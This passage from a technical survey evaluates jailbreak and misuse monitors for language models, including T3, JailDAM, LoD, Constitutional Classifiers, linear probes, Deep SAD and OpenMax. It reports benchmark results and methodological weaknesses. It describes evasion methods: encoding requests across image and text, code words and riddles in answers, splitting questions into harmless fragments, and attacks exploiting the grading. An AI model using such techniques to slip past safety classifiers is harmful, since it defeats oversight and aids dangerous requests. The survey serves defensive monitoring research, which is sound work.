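T3 then draws a ball around each point. The ball around a safe reference prompt extends to its k-th nearest neighbour among the reference prompts, while the ball around a prompt under test extends to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other prompts under test. Four features describe how the balls overlap.

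| Feature | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Precision | Whether the test prompt lies inside at least one reference ball |
| Density | How many reference balls contain the test prompt |
| Recall | The share of reference prompts inside the test prompt's ball |
| Coverage | Whether at least one reference prompt lies inside the test prompt's ball |

With three embedding models, each prompt gets 12 numbers. T3 fits either a one-class SVM or a Gaussian mixture to the numbers for safe prompts. The Gaussian mixture describes the data as a sum of up to 64 Gaussians and gives a high anomaly score to any prompt that is improbable under that sum.

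On six collections of toxic comments and hate speech, the one-class SVM version reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.99. The reported FPR@95 on OffensEval, a set of offensive tweets, was 2%, compared with 52% for the best competing filter. The results on harmful requests were much more mixed. The ranges in the table below cover the two versions of T3, and the last column gives the best AUROC among the guard models and commercial filters compared.

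| Test set | T3's AUROC | T3's reported FPR@95 | Best guard model or filter (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.96–0.97 | 16–17% | 0.89 |
| HarmBench | 0.76–0.81 | 59–67% | 0.89 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.76–0.86 | 45–54% | 0.84 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.76–0.83 | 59–68% | 0.88 |
| BeaverTails | 0.61–0.73 | 78–88% | 0.85 |
| XSTest | 0.58–0.68 | 81–88% | 0.84 |

T3 had the highest AUROC on two of the six sets, which is still notable for a system trained without harmful examples. The XSTest figure is hard to interpret because the benchmark mixes unsafe prompts with harmless ones that sound dangerous, and Ganguly and colleagues do not specify which they counted as attacks. If they included the harmless ones, a low AUROC would partly reflect T3 correctly treating those prompts as normal.

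The FPR@95 figures appear to be the share of attacks missed when 95% of safe prompts pass, although the paper defines the measure in the usual way, as a share of safe prompts. In one test with 46 attacks and 250 safe prompts, the reported figure is 4.35%, which matches 2 of the 46 attacks but no whole number of the safe prompts. If the figures do measure missed attacks, T3 catches about 84% of AdvBench at a 5% false positive rate, but only 33% to 41% of HarmBench.

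The comparison is also somewhat unfair to guard models. Some of them output only a verdict, which the team converted into a few fixed scores, leaving almost no choice of threshold. Several then had an FPR@95 of 100%. When the team instead used the internal probabilities of one of these models, Llama Guard 3, its FPR@95 on HarmBench fell from 100% to 36%, which is better than either version of T3.

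In the main experiments, the safe test prompts were held out from the same collections as the training prompts, while the toxic examples came from other places, such as Twitter and the comment sections of news sites. A detector could therefore score very well just by distinguishing chatbot instructions from tweets. The safe prompts did not include harmless tweets, which would have tested for this.

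The tests on specialised subjects have the same gap. T3 reached an AUROC above 0.99 on prompts that violate policies on code, but the safe prompts for comparison came from the general collection, so a software company cannot tell how many ordinary coding requests T3 would flag. OR-Bench does contain safe prompts that resemble harmful ones, and T3 reached AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.93 there. But for that test the team trained T3 on 3,500 safe prompts from OR-Bench, so the result shows that T3 can learn a difficult kind of legitimate use from examples, not how it treats a kind it has not seen.

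**Other languages.** Ganguly and colleagues report that T3, trained on safe English text, works in more than 14 languages, with AUROCs of about 0.98 in every language on one benchmark. Only the harmful prompts varied by language, however. With no benign Hindi prompts to misclassify, a monitor that flagged everything in Hindi could get the same AUROC for Hindi. The results therefore don't show whether T3 recognises harm in any language or treats foreign languages as unusual.

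Recall and coverage use the distance from a test prompt to other test prompts, so a prompt's score depends on the rest of the batch. In a benchmark with thousands of similar attacks, each attack has close neighbours, so its ball is small and may contain no safe reference prompts, which makes the attack look highly abnormal. A lone attack in live traffic would have mostly legitimate neighbours and a larger ball.

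Removing these two features and keeping only precision and density raised the reported FPR@95 from less than 2% to between 21% and 35%. The best results may therefore get worse when attacks are rare. An operator could reduce the problem by measuring each new prompt against a fixed batch of ordinary traffic, but the attack's ball would still lack the close neighbours it had in the benchmark.

The choice of embedding model also matters. T3's results on the toxicity tests got worse with larger embedding models. On OffensEval, the one-class SVM's AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.89 with a 4-billion-parameter model and to 0.90 with an 8-billion-parameter model. A builder cannot assume that a more capable model gives a better representation for this purpose, and cannot check directly without attack examples.

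### JailDAM and a simpler rival

JailDAM, which Nian and colleagues introduced in 2025, detects jailbreaks of models that read both images and text. It represents each input with CLIP, a model that gives similar vectors to images and the texts that describe them, and compares the result with a memory of short descriptions of unsafe content. It passes these comparisons to an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it. The autoencoder is trained only on benign inputs, so it should reconstruct others badly, and JailDAM treats a large error as a sign of attack. JailDAM also updates the memory during use.

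The design needs no examples of jailbreaks, but the descriptions in its memory give it information about harm, so it is less purely one-class than a monitor that measures distance from normal prompts.

Hua and colleagues tried their simple one-class detectors on JailDAM's own test. The detector that used Mahalanobis distance in LLaVA's representation beat JailDAM on every set of attacks.

| Attacks | JailDAM (AUROC) | Mahalanobis distance (AUROC) |
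|---|---|---|
| All | 0.955 | 0.994 |
| MM-SafetyBench | 0.913 | 0.992 |
| FigStep | 0.961 | 0.996 |
| JailbreakV-28K | 0.947 | 0.997 |

Part of the simple methods' advantage over JailDAM came from using the protected model's activations, which JailDAM does not use. With FLAVA's representation instead, Mahalanobis distance still beat JailDAM, but nearest-neighbour distance did worse than JailDAM.

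The test was small as well as easy. Its benign examples came from MM-Vet v2, a benchmark of 517 questions about images. Only about 100 of them were left for testing, so a single false alarm changes the false positive rate by about one percentage point. JailDAM flagged many benign inputs from other sources.

### Learning to Detect

Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, observe that a jailbreak mainly changes a model's final output. The model's intermediate layers may still contain signs that the request is harmful. Their system, Learning to Detect (LoD), looks for those signs in three steps.

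1. **Train a small classifier for each layer.** It reads the activations e at the last token of the input and estimates the probability that the input is unsafe, sigmoid(w·e + b), where w and b are learned. Training uses 100 safe and 100 unsafe inputs. The unsafe ones are plain harmful requests with matching images, and none is a jailbreak.
2. **Collect the probabilities into a vector S**, with one number per layer, leaving out layers whose classifier is less than 90% accurate on validation data.
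3. **Train an autoencoder on S for 320 safe inputs.** For a new input, the score is the squared reconstruction error, ‖Ŝ − S‖², where Ŝ is the rebuilt vector.

Only the autoencoder in LoD is a one-class model. Its input is a representation learned from labelled examples, so LoD shows how well one-class detection works after a classifier has extracted information about safety.

The team tested LoD on three open models (LLaVA, Qwen2.5-VL and CogVLM) against six jailbreak methods not used in training. The safe prompts for training and testing came from different datasets, so this is a stronger test than those of T3 and JailDAM. The ranges below cover the three models.

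| Attack | Technique | AUROC | Recall at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FC-Attack | Puts the request in a flowchart | 0.990–1.000 | 48–100% |
| JOOD | Transforms the input into an unfamiliar form | 0.967–0.989 | 44–82% |
| HADES | Builds and perturbs a harmful image | 0.998–0.999 | 98–100% |
| VAJM | Makes small, calculated changes to an image | 0.994–1.000 | 80–100% |
| UMK | Changes both the image and the start of the text | 0.976–0.992 | 22–90% |
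| MML | Encodes the request across image and text | 0.880–0.965 | 0% |

An MML attack might mirror the text of a request in an image, supply a scrambled list of its words, and ask the model to reconstruct the request for a game. On LLaVA, LoD has an AUROC of 0.965 against this attack but catches none of it at a 1% false positive rate. The attacks all score higher than most safe prompts, but more than 1% of safe prompts score higher still, including a request for Python code that reproduces a figure. The easiest attack for one detector can be the hardest for another. GradSafe, a detector that examines the model's gradients, had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on MML with all three models, but only 0.03 on UMK with LLaVA.

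In an earlier version of the work, *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), LoD's results depended on the choice of safe test prompts. The paper mainly used safe prompts from SEED-Bench, a set of questions about images. With these, LoD had an average AUROC of 0.9999 on all three models and caught every MML attack at a 1% false positive rate. With safe prompts from MM-Vet2, the average AUROC fell to between 0.97 and 0.98.

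The difference came from the safe prompts. On LLaVA, MML attacks had reconstruction errors between 0.44 and 0.54. The highest error for a SEED-Bench prompt was 0.24, but MM-Vet2 prompts reached 0.75. For every model, the average error was at least ten times higher on MM-Vet2 than on SEED-Bench. The team had set its thresholds with a third set of safe prompts. LLaVA's threshold was 0.075, so an MM-Vet2 prompt with the average error of 0.107 would be flagged.

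However, LoD does not flag every unfamiliar subject. Liang and colleagues tested it on harmless university-level questions in art, computer science and mathematics. On LLaVA, the average errors for these questions were between 0.03 and 0.11, similar to or lower than for MM-Vet2, while the averages for the six attacks were between 0.48 and 0.90. Liang and colleagues do not report a false positive rate for this experiment, but the scores suggest that the safety classifiers filter out much of the variation in topic that would cause false alarms in a plain distance detector.

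**Adding unsafe examples.** Liang and colleagues also tried training the autoencoder on plain harmful requests. The modified objective was

error on safe inputs + 0.1 · max(0, 2 − error on unsafe inputs),

which penalises the autoencoder for rebuilding unsafe inputs well. The average AUROC rose slightly on LLaVA, from 0.982 to 0.985, and hardly changed on CogVLM. On Qwen2.5-VL it fell from 0.984 to 0.973.

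The averages hide larger changes in opposite directions. Detection of MML improved on all three models, most on CogVLM, where AUROC rose from 0.88 to 0.99. Detection of JOOD got worse on all three, falling from 0.99 to 0.90 on Qwen2.5-VL. A likely explanation is that plain harmful requests differ from safe ones in a particular way, and the autoencoder became more sensitive to attacks that differ in that way and less sensitive to others. The experiment provides little evidence about training on known jailbreaks, since the added examples contained none. The per-layer classifiers had also already been trained on plain harmful requests, so the autoencoder may have had little left to gain from them.

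### Must a jailbreak look unusual?

A jailbreak doesn't have to use unusual language, so even a good model of normal traffic can miss some. An attacker only needs a prompt that the model answers and the monitor doesn't flag, and one who knows about the monitor has a reason to search for ordinary-looking prompts. Tint observes in *PROOD* that existing out-of-distribution methods often struggle with prompts that are deliberately obscure or look harmless. Ganguly and colleagues argue instead that adversarial prompts *must* depart from the patterns of ordinary language to exploit a model's weaknesses. If this were true, a good enough model of normal use would catch every jailbreak.

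The best evidence for the claim is a test on HILL, a technique that rewrites harmful requests as questions from a curious student. T3 separated the rewritten requests from safe prompts with an AUROC of 0.98, even though they were written to look innocent. But the test had only 46 attacks, and all the safe prompts came from one collection, Dolly. T3 may have detected HILL's phrasing, so the right comparison would have been genuine questions from students.

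On WildGuardMix, a larger collection with human labels, the AUROC was 0.86 to 0.89. Prompts labeled either "harmful" or "adversarial" counted as attacks, including harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak. The result is therefore stronger evidence that jailbreak-like language is unusual than that harmful intent is.

Other results in the same paper count against the claim. The plain Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.27 on AdvBench, 0.23 on XSTest and 0.22 on MaliciousInstruct. Values this far below 0.5 mean the supposed attacks were usually closer to the centre of normal use than the safe prompts were. AdvBench consists of short, direct requests for harmful things, which may resemble typical chatbot instructions more than a long or eccentric safe prompt does. These requests are not jailbreaks in themselves, so T3's good result on AdvBench is weak evidence that it can detect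 jailbreaks.

LoD provides similar evidence from actual jailbreaks. In the earlier version, the team trained the autoencoder on the model's raw activations instead of the safety probabilities. Average AUROC fell to between 0.15 and 0.48, so the autoencoder tended to reconstruct attacks better than safe inputs. The attacks stood out only when the autoencoder used safety probabilities from classifiers trained on harmful requests.

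An AUROC of 0.15 would become 0.85 if the builder reversed the score and flagged the inputs with the smallest errors. But a builder with only normal traffic cannot know that the score needs reversing. A jailbreak may well be unusual by some measure, but the builder cannot tell which one from normal examples alone.

Ganguly and colleagues also prove that their features can distinguish safe from harmful prompts even when both occupy the same region, provided that their densities differ. The proof concerns averages over many prompts. For a large sample, the chance that a prompt's ball contains at least one safe reference prompt is approximately

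1 − exp(−λk·r),

where λ is the number of reference prompts divided by the number of test prompts, and r is the density of safe prompts at that point divided by the density of the prompts under test. With λ = 1 and k = 5, the chance is 99% where the densities are equal and 92% where safe prompts are half as dense. Over thousands of prompts, that difference would show clearly that the traffic had changed. For a single prompt it is very weak evidence, because most prompts in either region would give the same answer.

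Ganguly and colleagues found near-complete overlap in a dataset of paired chatbot responses, in which people had preferred one response to the other. They treated the preferred responses as safe and the rejected ones as harmful, and no method did much better than chance. Many pairs differed only in subtle wording, and the preferred responses also contained profanity and other toxic content. They conclude that the normal examples need careful selection. A company that uses last year's traffic as its normal examples faces the same problem, because any unnoticed misuse becomes part of what the monitor treats as normal.

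## Training a classifier on known attacks

Labelled attacks give a monitor's builder evidence about which differences between requests matter. How well a classifier handles a new attack depends on what it learned from the known ones.

### The objective and what it leaves open

A discriminative classifier gives each request a score z, called a logit, and converts it into a probability that the request is unsafe, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Training minimises the cross-entropy over n labelled examples,

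−(1/n) Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)],

where yᵢ is 1 for an unsafe example and 0 for a safe one. An unsafe example with p = 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, while one with p = 0.1 adds 2.30, so confident mistakes cost the most.

Every term in the sum belongs to a training example, so the objective doesn't constrain the scores of requests unlike all of them. Those scores depend on how the classifier extrapolates. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* that a standard classifier divides the network's output space in two with a flat boundary. Both sides extend without limit, as in the earlier two-dimensional example, so a request far from every safe example can still get a confident "safe". Their alternative, hypersphere classification, sets the probability of being normal to exp(−‖φ(x)‖²), where φ(x) is the network's output,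 so only requests with outputs near the origin count as normal.

Features that always occur together leave a similar gap. Suppose a classifier computes z = aT + bH − 4, where T is 1 if a request uses a role-play technique, H is 1 if it has a harmful aim, and each is otherwise 0. Every attack in its training data has both features and every safe request has neither, so the loss depends only on a + b. If a + b = 8, the classifier gives training attacks a 98% probability of being an attack and safe requests 2%, no matter how the 8 is split between a and b.

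| Weights | Harmful request with a new technique | Harmless role-play |
|---|---|---|
| a = 8, b = 0 | 2% | 98% |
| a = 4, b = 4 | 50% | 50% |
| a = 0, b = 8 | 98% | 2% |

The training examples are not enough to determine which of the three is right, but the builder can resolve this by adding harmful requests in plain words and harmless role-plays. Real text has many more features than this, including some that only indicate which dataset an example came from.

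### Guard models and probes

A guard model starts as an ordinary language model, so it can already distinguish many subjects and phrasings before training on safety labels. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, two widely used examples, take a written policy as input along with the conversation, so in principle an operator can cover a new kind of misuse by editing the policy. Liu, Baldini and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training*, found that such models overfit the policies they were trained on and adapt poorly to new ones. When they varied the policies during training, a model with 1 billion parameters matched or beat existing guard models with 8 billion on unseen policies. Someone must still write the relevant policy, which is a problem when the monitored model misbehaves in a way nobody foresaw.

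A classifier's performance also depends on the model it is trained from. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers for Anthropic from several versions of the same model, and the version without any safety training worked best. They suggest that a safety-trained model has already learned a broad definition of harm, for example one that counts every discussion of explosives as harmful, and that this conflicts with a narrower definition.

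A linear probe is much simpler. At every token, it applies the same formula as LoD's per-layer classifiers to the protected model's activations, either from one layer or from all layers joined together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) estimates that for a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

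Training a probe to stop a response midway raises a difficulty, because each label covers a whole conversation. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless text and only one turns harmful. Ordinary cross-entropy pushes the probe towards 50% on the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues first average the logits over 16 tokens, so that a single odd token cannot trigger a flag. They then weight the loss at each token by

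exp(zₜ/τ) / Σ exp(zₛ/τ),

where zₜ is the averaged logit and the sum runs over the conversation. With τ = 1, a token with a logit of 3 gets about 400 times the weight of one with a logit of −3. The probe can therefore call the opening harmless at almost no cost, while a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation is expensive.

The probe was tested on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers, people paid to attack the system. At a threshold where it refused 0.1% of chats in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. The probe nearly matched a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

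### Recognising the technique or the harm

An attacker can completely reword a jailbreak and still want the same answer. Instructions for making a chemical weapon contain much the same steps whichever prompt produced them, so a classifier that checks responses may catch a jailbreak whose prompt is unlike anything in its training data.

Sharma and colleagues found some support for this. They built 5,681 jailbreak attempts from techniques that they had left out when generating variations for training. Their output classifiers did better on these attempts than on those with familiar techniques. One likely reason is that the novelty was in the prompts, and the responses need not have been unusual. Another reason they suggest is that the new jailbreaks more often damaged the model's answers, and the garbled answers probably looked suspicious. The classifiers would lose that advantage against a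 jailbreak that left the answers intact.

Attackers can also disguise the response. In later tests of Anthropic's classifiers, red-teamers got the model to call chemicals "food flavorings", or to answer in riddles and metaphors. An output classifier given only the response cannot decode such a substitution if the key is in the prompt. In another attack, attackers split a harmful question across the functions of a computer program and ask the model to reassemble it, so a prompt classifier receives only harmless fragments.

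Disguising an attack usually makes the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two disguised attacks on Claude Opus 4 with a set of difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one and to 49% under the other. The difference suggests that attackers can find disguises that reduce accuracy less. Cunningham and colleagues responded with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt together with the response as the model writes it.

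Reading the whole exchange is not enough for a classifier to recognise new kinds of harm. Sharma and colleagues trained one set of classifiers only on chemical weapons, and the examples they labelled harmless deliberately included requests about bombs, hacking and identity theft. This taught the classifiers to let other crimes through, which is reasonable if other safeguards handle them, but nobody should expect these classifiers to recognise dangers other than chemical weapons. A harmful task split into innocent-looking requests can also escape detection, because each answer may be harmless by itself. Catching it calls for what Wang and colleagues call a session-level guard, which considers the whole conversation.

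### Constitutional Classifiers

Collecting real examples of people seeking chemical weapons is difficult, so Sharma and colleagues generated their training data from written rules, which they call a constitution. The rules list restricted content, such as purifying a controlled chemical, and permitted content, such as school chemistry or the properties of household products. A language model without safety training wrote requests and answers for each rule. The team created more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and applying known jailbreak techniques, then added ordinary requests written by contractors. If a new threat appears, the team can change the rules and generate new data.

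Adding training examples generated from the permitted list improved attack detection by more than 40%, even though training already included a fixed pool of ordinary requests. This is probably because, when a classifier gives harmless chemistry high scores, the builder has to raise the threshold to keep false refusals down, and more attacks then fall below it.

Sharma and colleagues report results for two main systems, which are easy to run together.

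| | Prototype | Later system |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Test | Red-teaming by people, about 4,700 hours | Automated jailbreaks |
| Result | No report answered all ten target questions | Blocked 95% of attempts, compared with 14% without classifiers |
| Refusals on Anthropic's chat service | About 44% of traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |
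| Extra computing cost | Not reported | 23.7% |

In a test of the prototype, 183 active red-teamers could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly every question in a subject. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of an answer from an unprotected model. Of 113 reports, nine described attacks that got answers to more than six questions. Many of the best attacks exploited the grading, either by rewording a question until it was nearly innocent or by getting the model to write very long answers that happened to include the expected terms.

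The strongest evidence from human attackers comes from a system that refused far too many requests to be usable. The later system was practical, but no human red-teamers attacked it. Its automated test included new techniques but always used the same ten questions, on the subject the system was trained on, so it measured generalisation to new techniques but not to new harms. The team also used the jailbreak dataset to choose the thresholds, which may have improved the result slightly.

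A low average refusal rate can hide a much higher rate for particular users. The later system wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, which is written for specialists. A chemical research company using it would face far more wrongful refusals than the 0.38% average. Larger classifiers generally made fewer false flags at the same level of robustness.

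Cunningham and colleagues (2026) compare four systems. The first is their own version of the older design, with separate classifiers for prompts and responses. The second is a single exchange classifier. The third runs an exchange classifier that needs little compute on everything, and a better one on whatever the first flags. The fourth is the production system, in which a probe checks traffic first and passes about 5.5% of it to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is a weighted combination of the probe's logit (0.55) and the classifier's (0.45).

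In the table, a serious vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Refusals in production traffic | Serious vulnerabilities | Red-teaming attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
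| Two-stage | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Production | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The cost saving is large and clear, but the improvement in refusals is smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare the production system's 0.05% with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, and two of the newer systems refused less than the production one. All these rates are low. In the earlier example of a million requests with 100 attacks, a monitor that flagged 0.05% of traffic would raise 500 flags, at most 100 of them correct.

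The evidence on robustness is weaker because the counts are small. If the production system and the older design were equally vulnerable, a result at least this favourable to the production system would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts. If they were as vulnerable as the older design, an advantage that large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. The campaigns also differed in their rewards, some of their questions and the model under attack.

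No participant found a universal jailbreak for the production system in an estimated 1,736 hours. The bounty programme also found none for the two-stage system, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and substantial effort. The production result therefore gives some idea of how much work such an attack takes, but a universal jailbreak may still exist.

In the experiments, the probe and the Haiku-based classifier also seemed to share fewer mistakes than two separate classifiers did. Their scores on jailbreaks were less correlated, although all three had learned from the same kind of data. Combining the probe with a classifier therefore stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers.

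### Adding a few known anomalies to a one-class model

Anthropic could generate attacks in bulk because it knew which harms it wanted to stop. A builder with only a handful of attacks might prefer to keep a one-class model and use them to improve it. *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* does this with a method called Deep SAD. Let d be the squared distance between an example's position in the network's output and the centre c. Leaving out the usual penalty on large weights, the objective is

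(1/(n + m)) · [Σ_U d + η Σ_N d + η Σ_A 1/d],

where U is the set of n unlabelled examples, most of them presumably normal, and N and A are the labelled normal examples and anomalies, m in all. The number η controls how much the labels count.

The loss rises as normal examples move away from the centre and as anomalies move towards it. An anomaly at d = 0.1 adds 10 to the last sum, while one at d = 4 adds only 0.25. The objective does not depend on which direction an anomaly moves or whether anomalies end up near each other, so it does not assume that they are alike. With enough labelled anomalies, it also prevents the collapse that can occur in Deep SVDD, because mapping everything to c would make 1/d enormous.

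The main experiment repeated the one-against-nine image test used for Deep SVDD, but added labelled anomalies from one of the nine abnormal classes to the training data, so only the other eight were new. The table gives the average AUROC over 90 combinations, with labelled anomalies making up 1% or 20% of the training data. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing.

| Images | Deep SVDD, no labels | Deep SAD, 1% | Classifier, 1% | Deep SAD, 20% | Classifier, 20% |
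|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.928 | 0.964 | 0.928 | 0.969 | 0.956 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.892 | 0.900 | 0.744 | 0.910 | 0.814 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.609 | 0.726 | 0.556 | 0.819 | 0.805 |

With few labels, the ordinary classifier did no better than the model trained without labels, and on two of the datasets it did considerably worse. Deep SAD improved on Deep SVDD every time. A wider variety of labelled anomalies also helped, and on the two simpler datasets the classifier caught up once its examples covered enough classes.

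Deep SAD is less reliable when the supposedly normal data contain anomalies, as a company's past traffic might. On Fashion-MNIST, with 5% of the data labelled, its AUROC fell from 0.905 to 0.748 when a fifth of the unlabelled examples were anomalies. The AUROC of Isolation Forest, an older method that uses no labels, fell only from 0.916 to 0.884.

### Outlier exposure, and why images may flatter it

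Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, showed that the extra examples do not have to be real anomalies. Training detectors against a large collection of unrelated data improved their detection of unseen anomalies in both images and text.

In *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection*, Ruff and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier to separate one class of images from outliers, which were random pictures from none of the classes used as anomalies in the test. On CIFAR-10 its average AUROC was 0.961, slightly ahead of hypersphere classification at 0.959, while the best method trained without outliers reached 0.901. On 30 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the classifier needed only 64 outliers to beat the previous best method, which had used many more. In a follow-up, *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, Liznerski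 (2022) reached 0.793 on the ImageNet test with a single well-chosen outlier, and found that the choice of outliers affected one-class methods less than classifiers.

These results seem to contradict the idea that a few examples cannot represent everything abnormal. Ruff and colleagues suggest an explanation specific to images. A photograph contains information at many scales, from fine texture to the overall scene, so one random picture provides many examples of what the normal class does not look like. To test this, they blurred the 64 outlier pictures to remove fine detail. Performance dropped quickly even with slight blurring, and with enough blurring, hypersphere classification overtook the ordinary classifier. On the simple digits of MNIST, hypersphere classification was better at every level of blurring.

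Text also has levels, from spelling and vocabulary up to subject and purpose. The earlier review by Ruff and colleagues distinguishes low-level anomalies, such as typing errors, from semantic ones, such as a customer review posted under the wrong product. It notes that semantic anomalies can closely resemble normal data on the surface. A random web page differs from a coding request at nearly every level, so it is easy to reject. A request for help stealing passwords may differ from normal coding work only in its purpose, and random web pages provide little information about that difference.

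The image tests also treat everything outside one class as abnormal. This might suit a service with a narrow use, such as the coding assistant. For a general chatbot, random text would include recipes, essays and other legitimate requests, so training a monitor to flag it could increase false alarms without helping it detect harm.

### When labelled anomalies make detection worse

*Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* concludes that builders should use labelled examples whenever they have them, but its evidence is mostly averages over many classes. Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, looked at the classes separately and found that labelled anomalies can improve detection of one kind of anomaly while worsening detection of another.

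The experiments covered six detectors and three datasets. Each detector was trained with and without labelled anomalies from one class, and the two versions were compared on their recall for every other class at the same target false positive rate. Whether the labelled anomalies raised or lowered recall depended on what they looked like.

- **Labelled anomalies similar to normal data.** Recall rose for anomalies like the labelled ones and often fell for others. In one test, on misuse of mobile phone frequencies, recall for the labelled kind and a close relative went from almost 0 to more than 93%. For two other kinds it fell by more than 50%.
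- **Labelled anomalies unlike normal data.** Recall rose for similar anomalies and changed little for the rest. With tops as the normal class and trainers as the labelled anomaly, recall reached at least 80% for trainers, sandals, boots and bags.
- **A mixture of both.** Recall rose for most classes. With tops as normal, and shirts and trainers as labelled anomalies, it still fell for trousers, whatever the proportions of the two.

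Ye and colleagues suggest that a detector has to change its scores a lot to separate anomalies that look almost normal, and that the change affects other anomalies unevenly. Retraining can also make a monitor miss more of an attack family whose own scores stay the same, because a wider spread of normal scores raises the threshold. Suppose normal scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an attack family has a mean of 3 and the same standard deviation. At a 5% false positive rate, the threshold is 1.64 and the monitor catches 91% of the family. If retraining doubles the standard deviation of normal scores, the threshold for the same false positive rate rises to 3.29 and the monitor catches only 39%.

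For a misuse monitor, this makes fluent, ordinary-looking jailbreaks the riskiest examples to add, although they are also the ones a builder most wants to catch. The experiments did not include text, but LoD showed a similar change when its training included plain harmful requests. It detected MML better and JOOD worse. After adding a new set of attacks, a builder should reset the threshold and compare each family's recall with what it was before, because the average can rise even if the monitor no longer catches one family.

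## Adding an "unknown" outcome to a classifier

A classifier trained on four kinds of request gives every request one of those four labels, even a request of a fifth kind. Open-set recognition adds an "unknown" outcome for inputs that belong to none of the known classes. Someone building a misuse monitor also has to decide whether an unfamiliar request is dangerous. Most research on open-set recognition has used photographs, where this question doesn't arise.

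### Open-space risk

*Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) gave the problem its first formal definition. The paper starts from the flat boundary of an ordinary classifier, where the region on each side extends without limit. A classifier trained to separate dogs from frogs and birds may therefore label a raccoon as a dog, however far the picture is from every training example.

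They call the region far from known data open space, because nobody has good grounds for assigning a known label there. Open-space risk is the share of a label's territory that consists of open space. If f(x) is 1 where the classifier assigns the label and 0 elsewhere,

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx,

where O is the open space that receives the label and S is a large ball containing both O and the training examples of the class.

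Suppose a classifier uses a single feature that runs from 0 to 100 and labels everything above 2 as malware, although all its malware training examples lie between 2 and 6. The label covers a length of 98, of which 94 is open space, so the risk is 94/98, or 0.96. Adding an upper limit at 8 reduces the risk to 2/6, or 0.33, without excluding any of those examples. Scheirer and colleagues propose a similar method, which adds a second flat boundary on the far side of the class.

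A classifier could bring the risk to zero by never using the label. The full objective therefore also counts mistakes on the training data:

minimise R_O(f) + λ·R_E(f),

where R_E is the error on known examples and λ sets how much it matters. Open-space risk measures volume, so it depends on the choice of representation in the same way that a one-class model does. It also has little bearing on a new class that lies close to a known one.

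### How OpenMax works

*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) introduced OpenMax, the first method to give a deep neural network an "unknown" outcome. An ordinary network computes a score vᵢ for each known class and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, e^vⱼ / Σ e^vᵢ. The probabilities must add up to 1, so some class always ranks highest. A builder could reject inputs whose top probability is low, but, as *Learning and the Unknown* (Boult et al., 2019) puts it, "uncertain is not unknown". Researchers have generated meaningless patterns that networks assign to a class with near certainty.

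OpenMax keeps the trained network and changes the last step.

1. **Find the centre of each class.** The builder averages the score vectors of the training examples that the network classified correctly.
2. **Model the most distant examples.** For each class, the builder takes the examples farthest from the centre (20 per class in the main experiment) and fits a Weibull distribution, which statisticians use for extreme values, to their distances. Leaving out a small shift, the probability that an input at distance d is an outlier is F(d) = 1 − exp[−(d/λ)^κ], where λ and κ differ from class to class.
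3. **Reduce the top scores.** OpenMax multiplies the scores of the α highest-scoring classes by wᵢ = 1 − [(α − i)/α]·F(dᵢ), where i is the rank of the class. The farther the input lies from a class, the more of that score it loses.
4. **Give the lost amounts to "unknown".** The new outcome gets the score v₀ = Σ vᵢ(1 − wᵢ).
5. **Compute the probabilities again, with "unknown" included.** OpenMax rejects the input if "unknown" comes out on top or if the highest probability falls below a chosen minimum.

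The method uses the scores for all classes together. A photograph of a hammerhead shark raises the scores for other sharks and for whales as well as for hammerheads, but not for baseballs. An artificial pattern may raise only the hammerhead score, which puts its set of scores far from the hammerhead centre.

### A small numerical case

Suppose the coding company's classifier has three classes: coding help, malware and password theft. With scores in that order, the class centres are (8,1,1), (1,8,3) and (1,3,8). Every class has λ = 3 and κ = 4, and α is 3.

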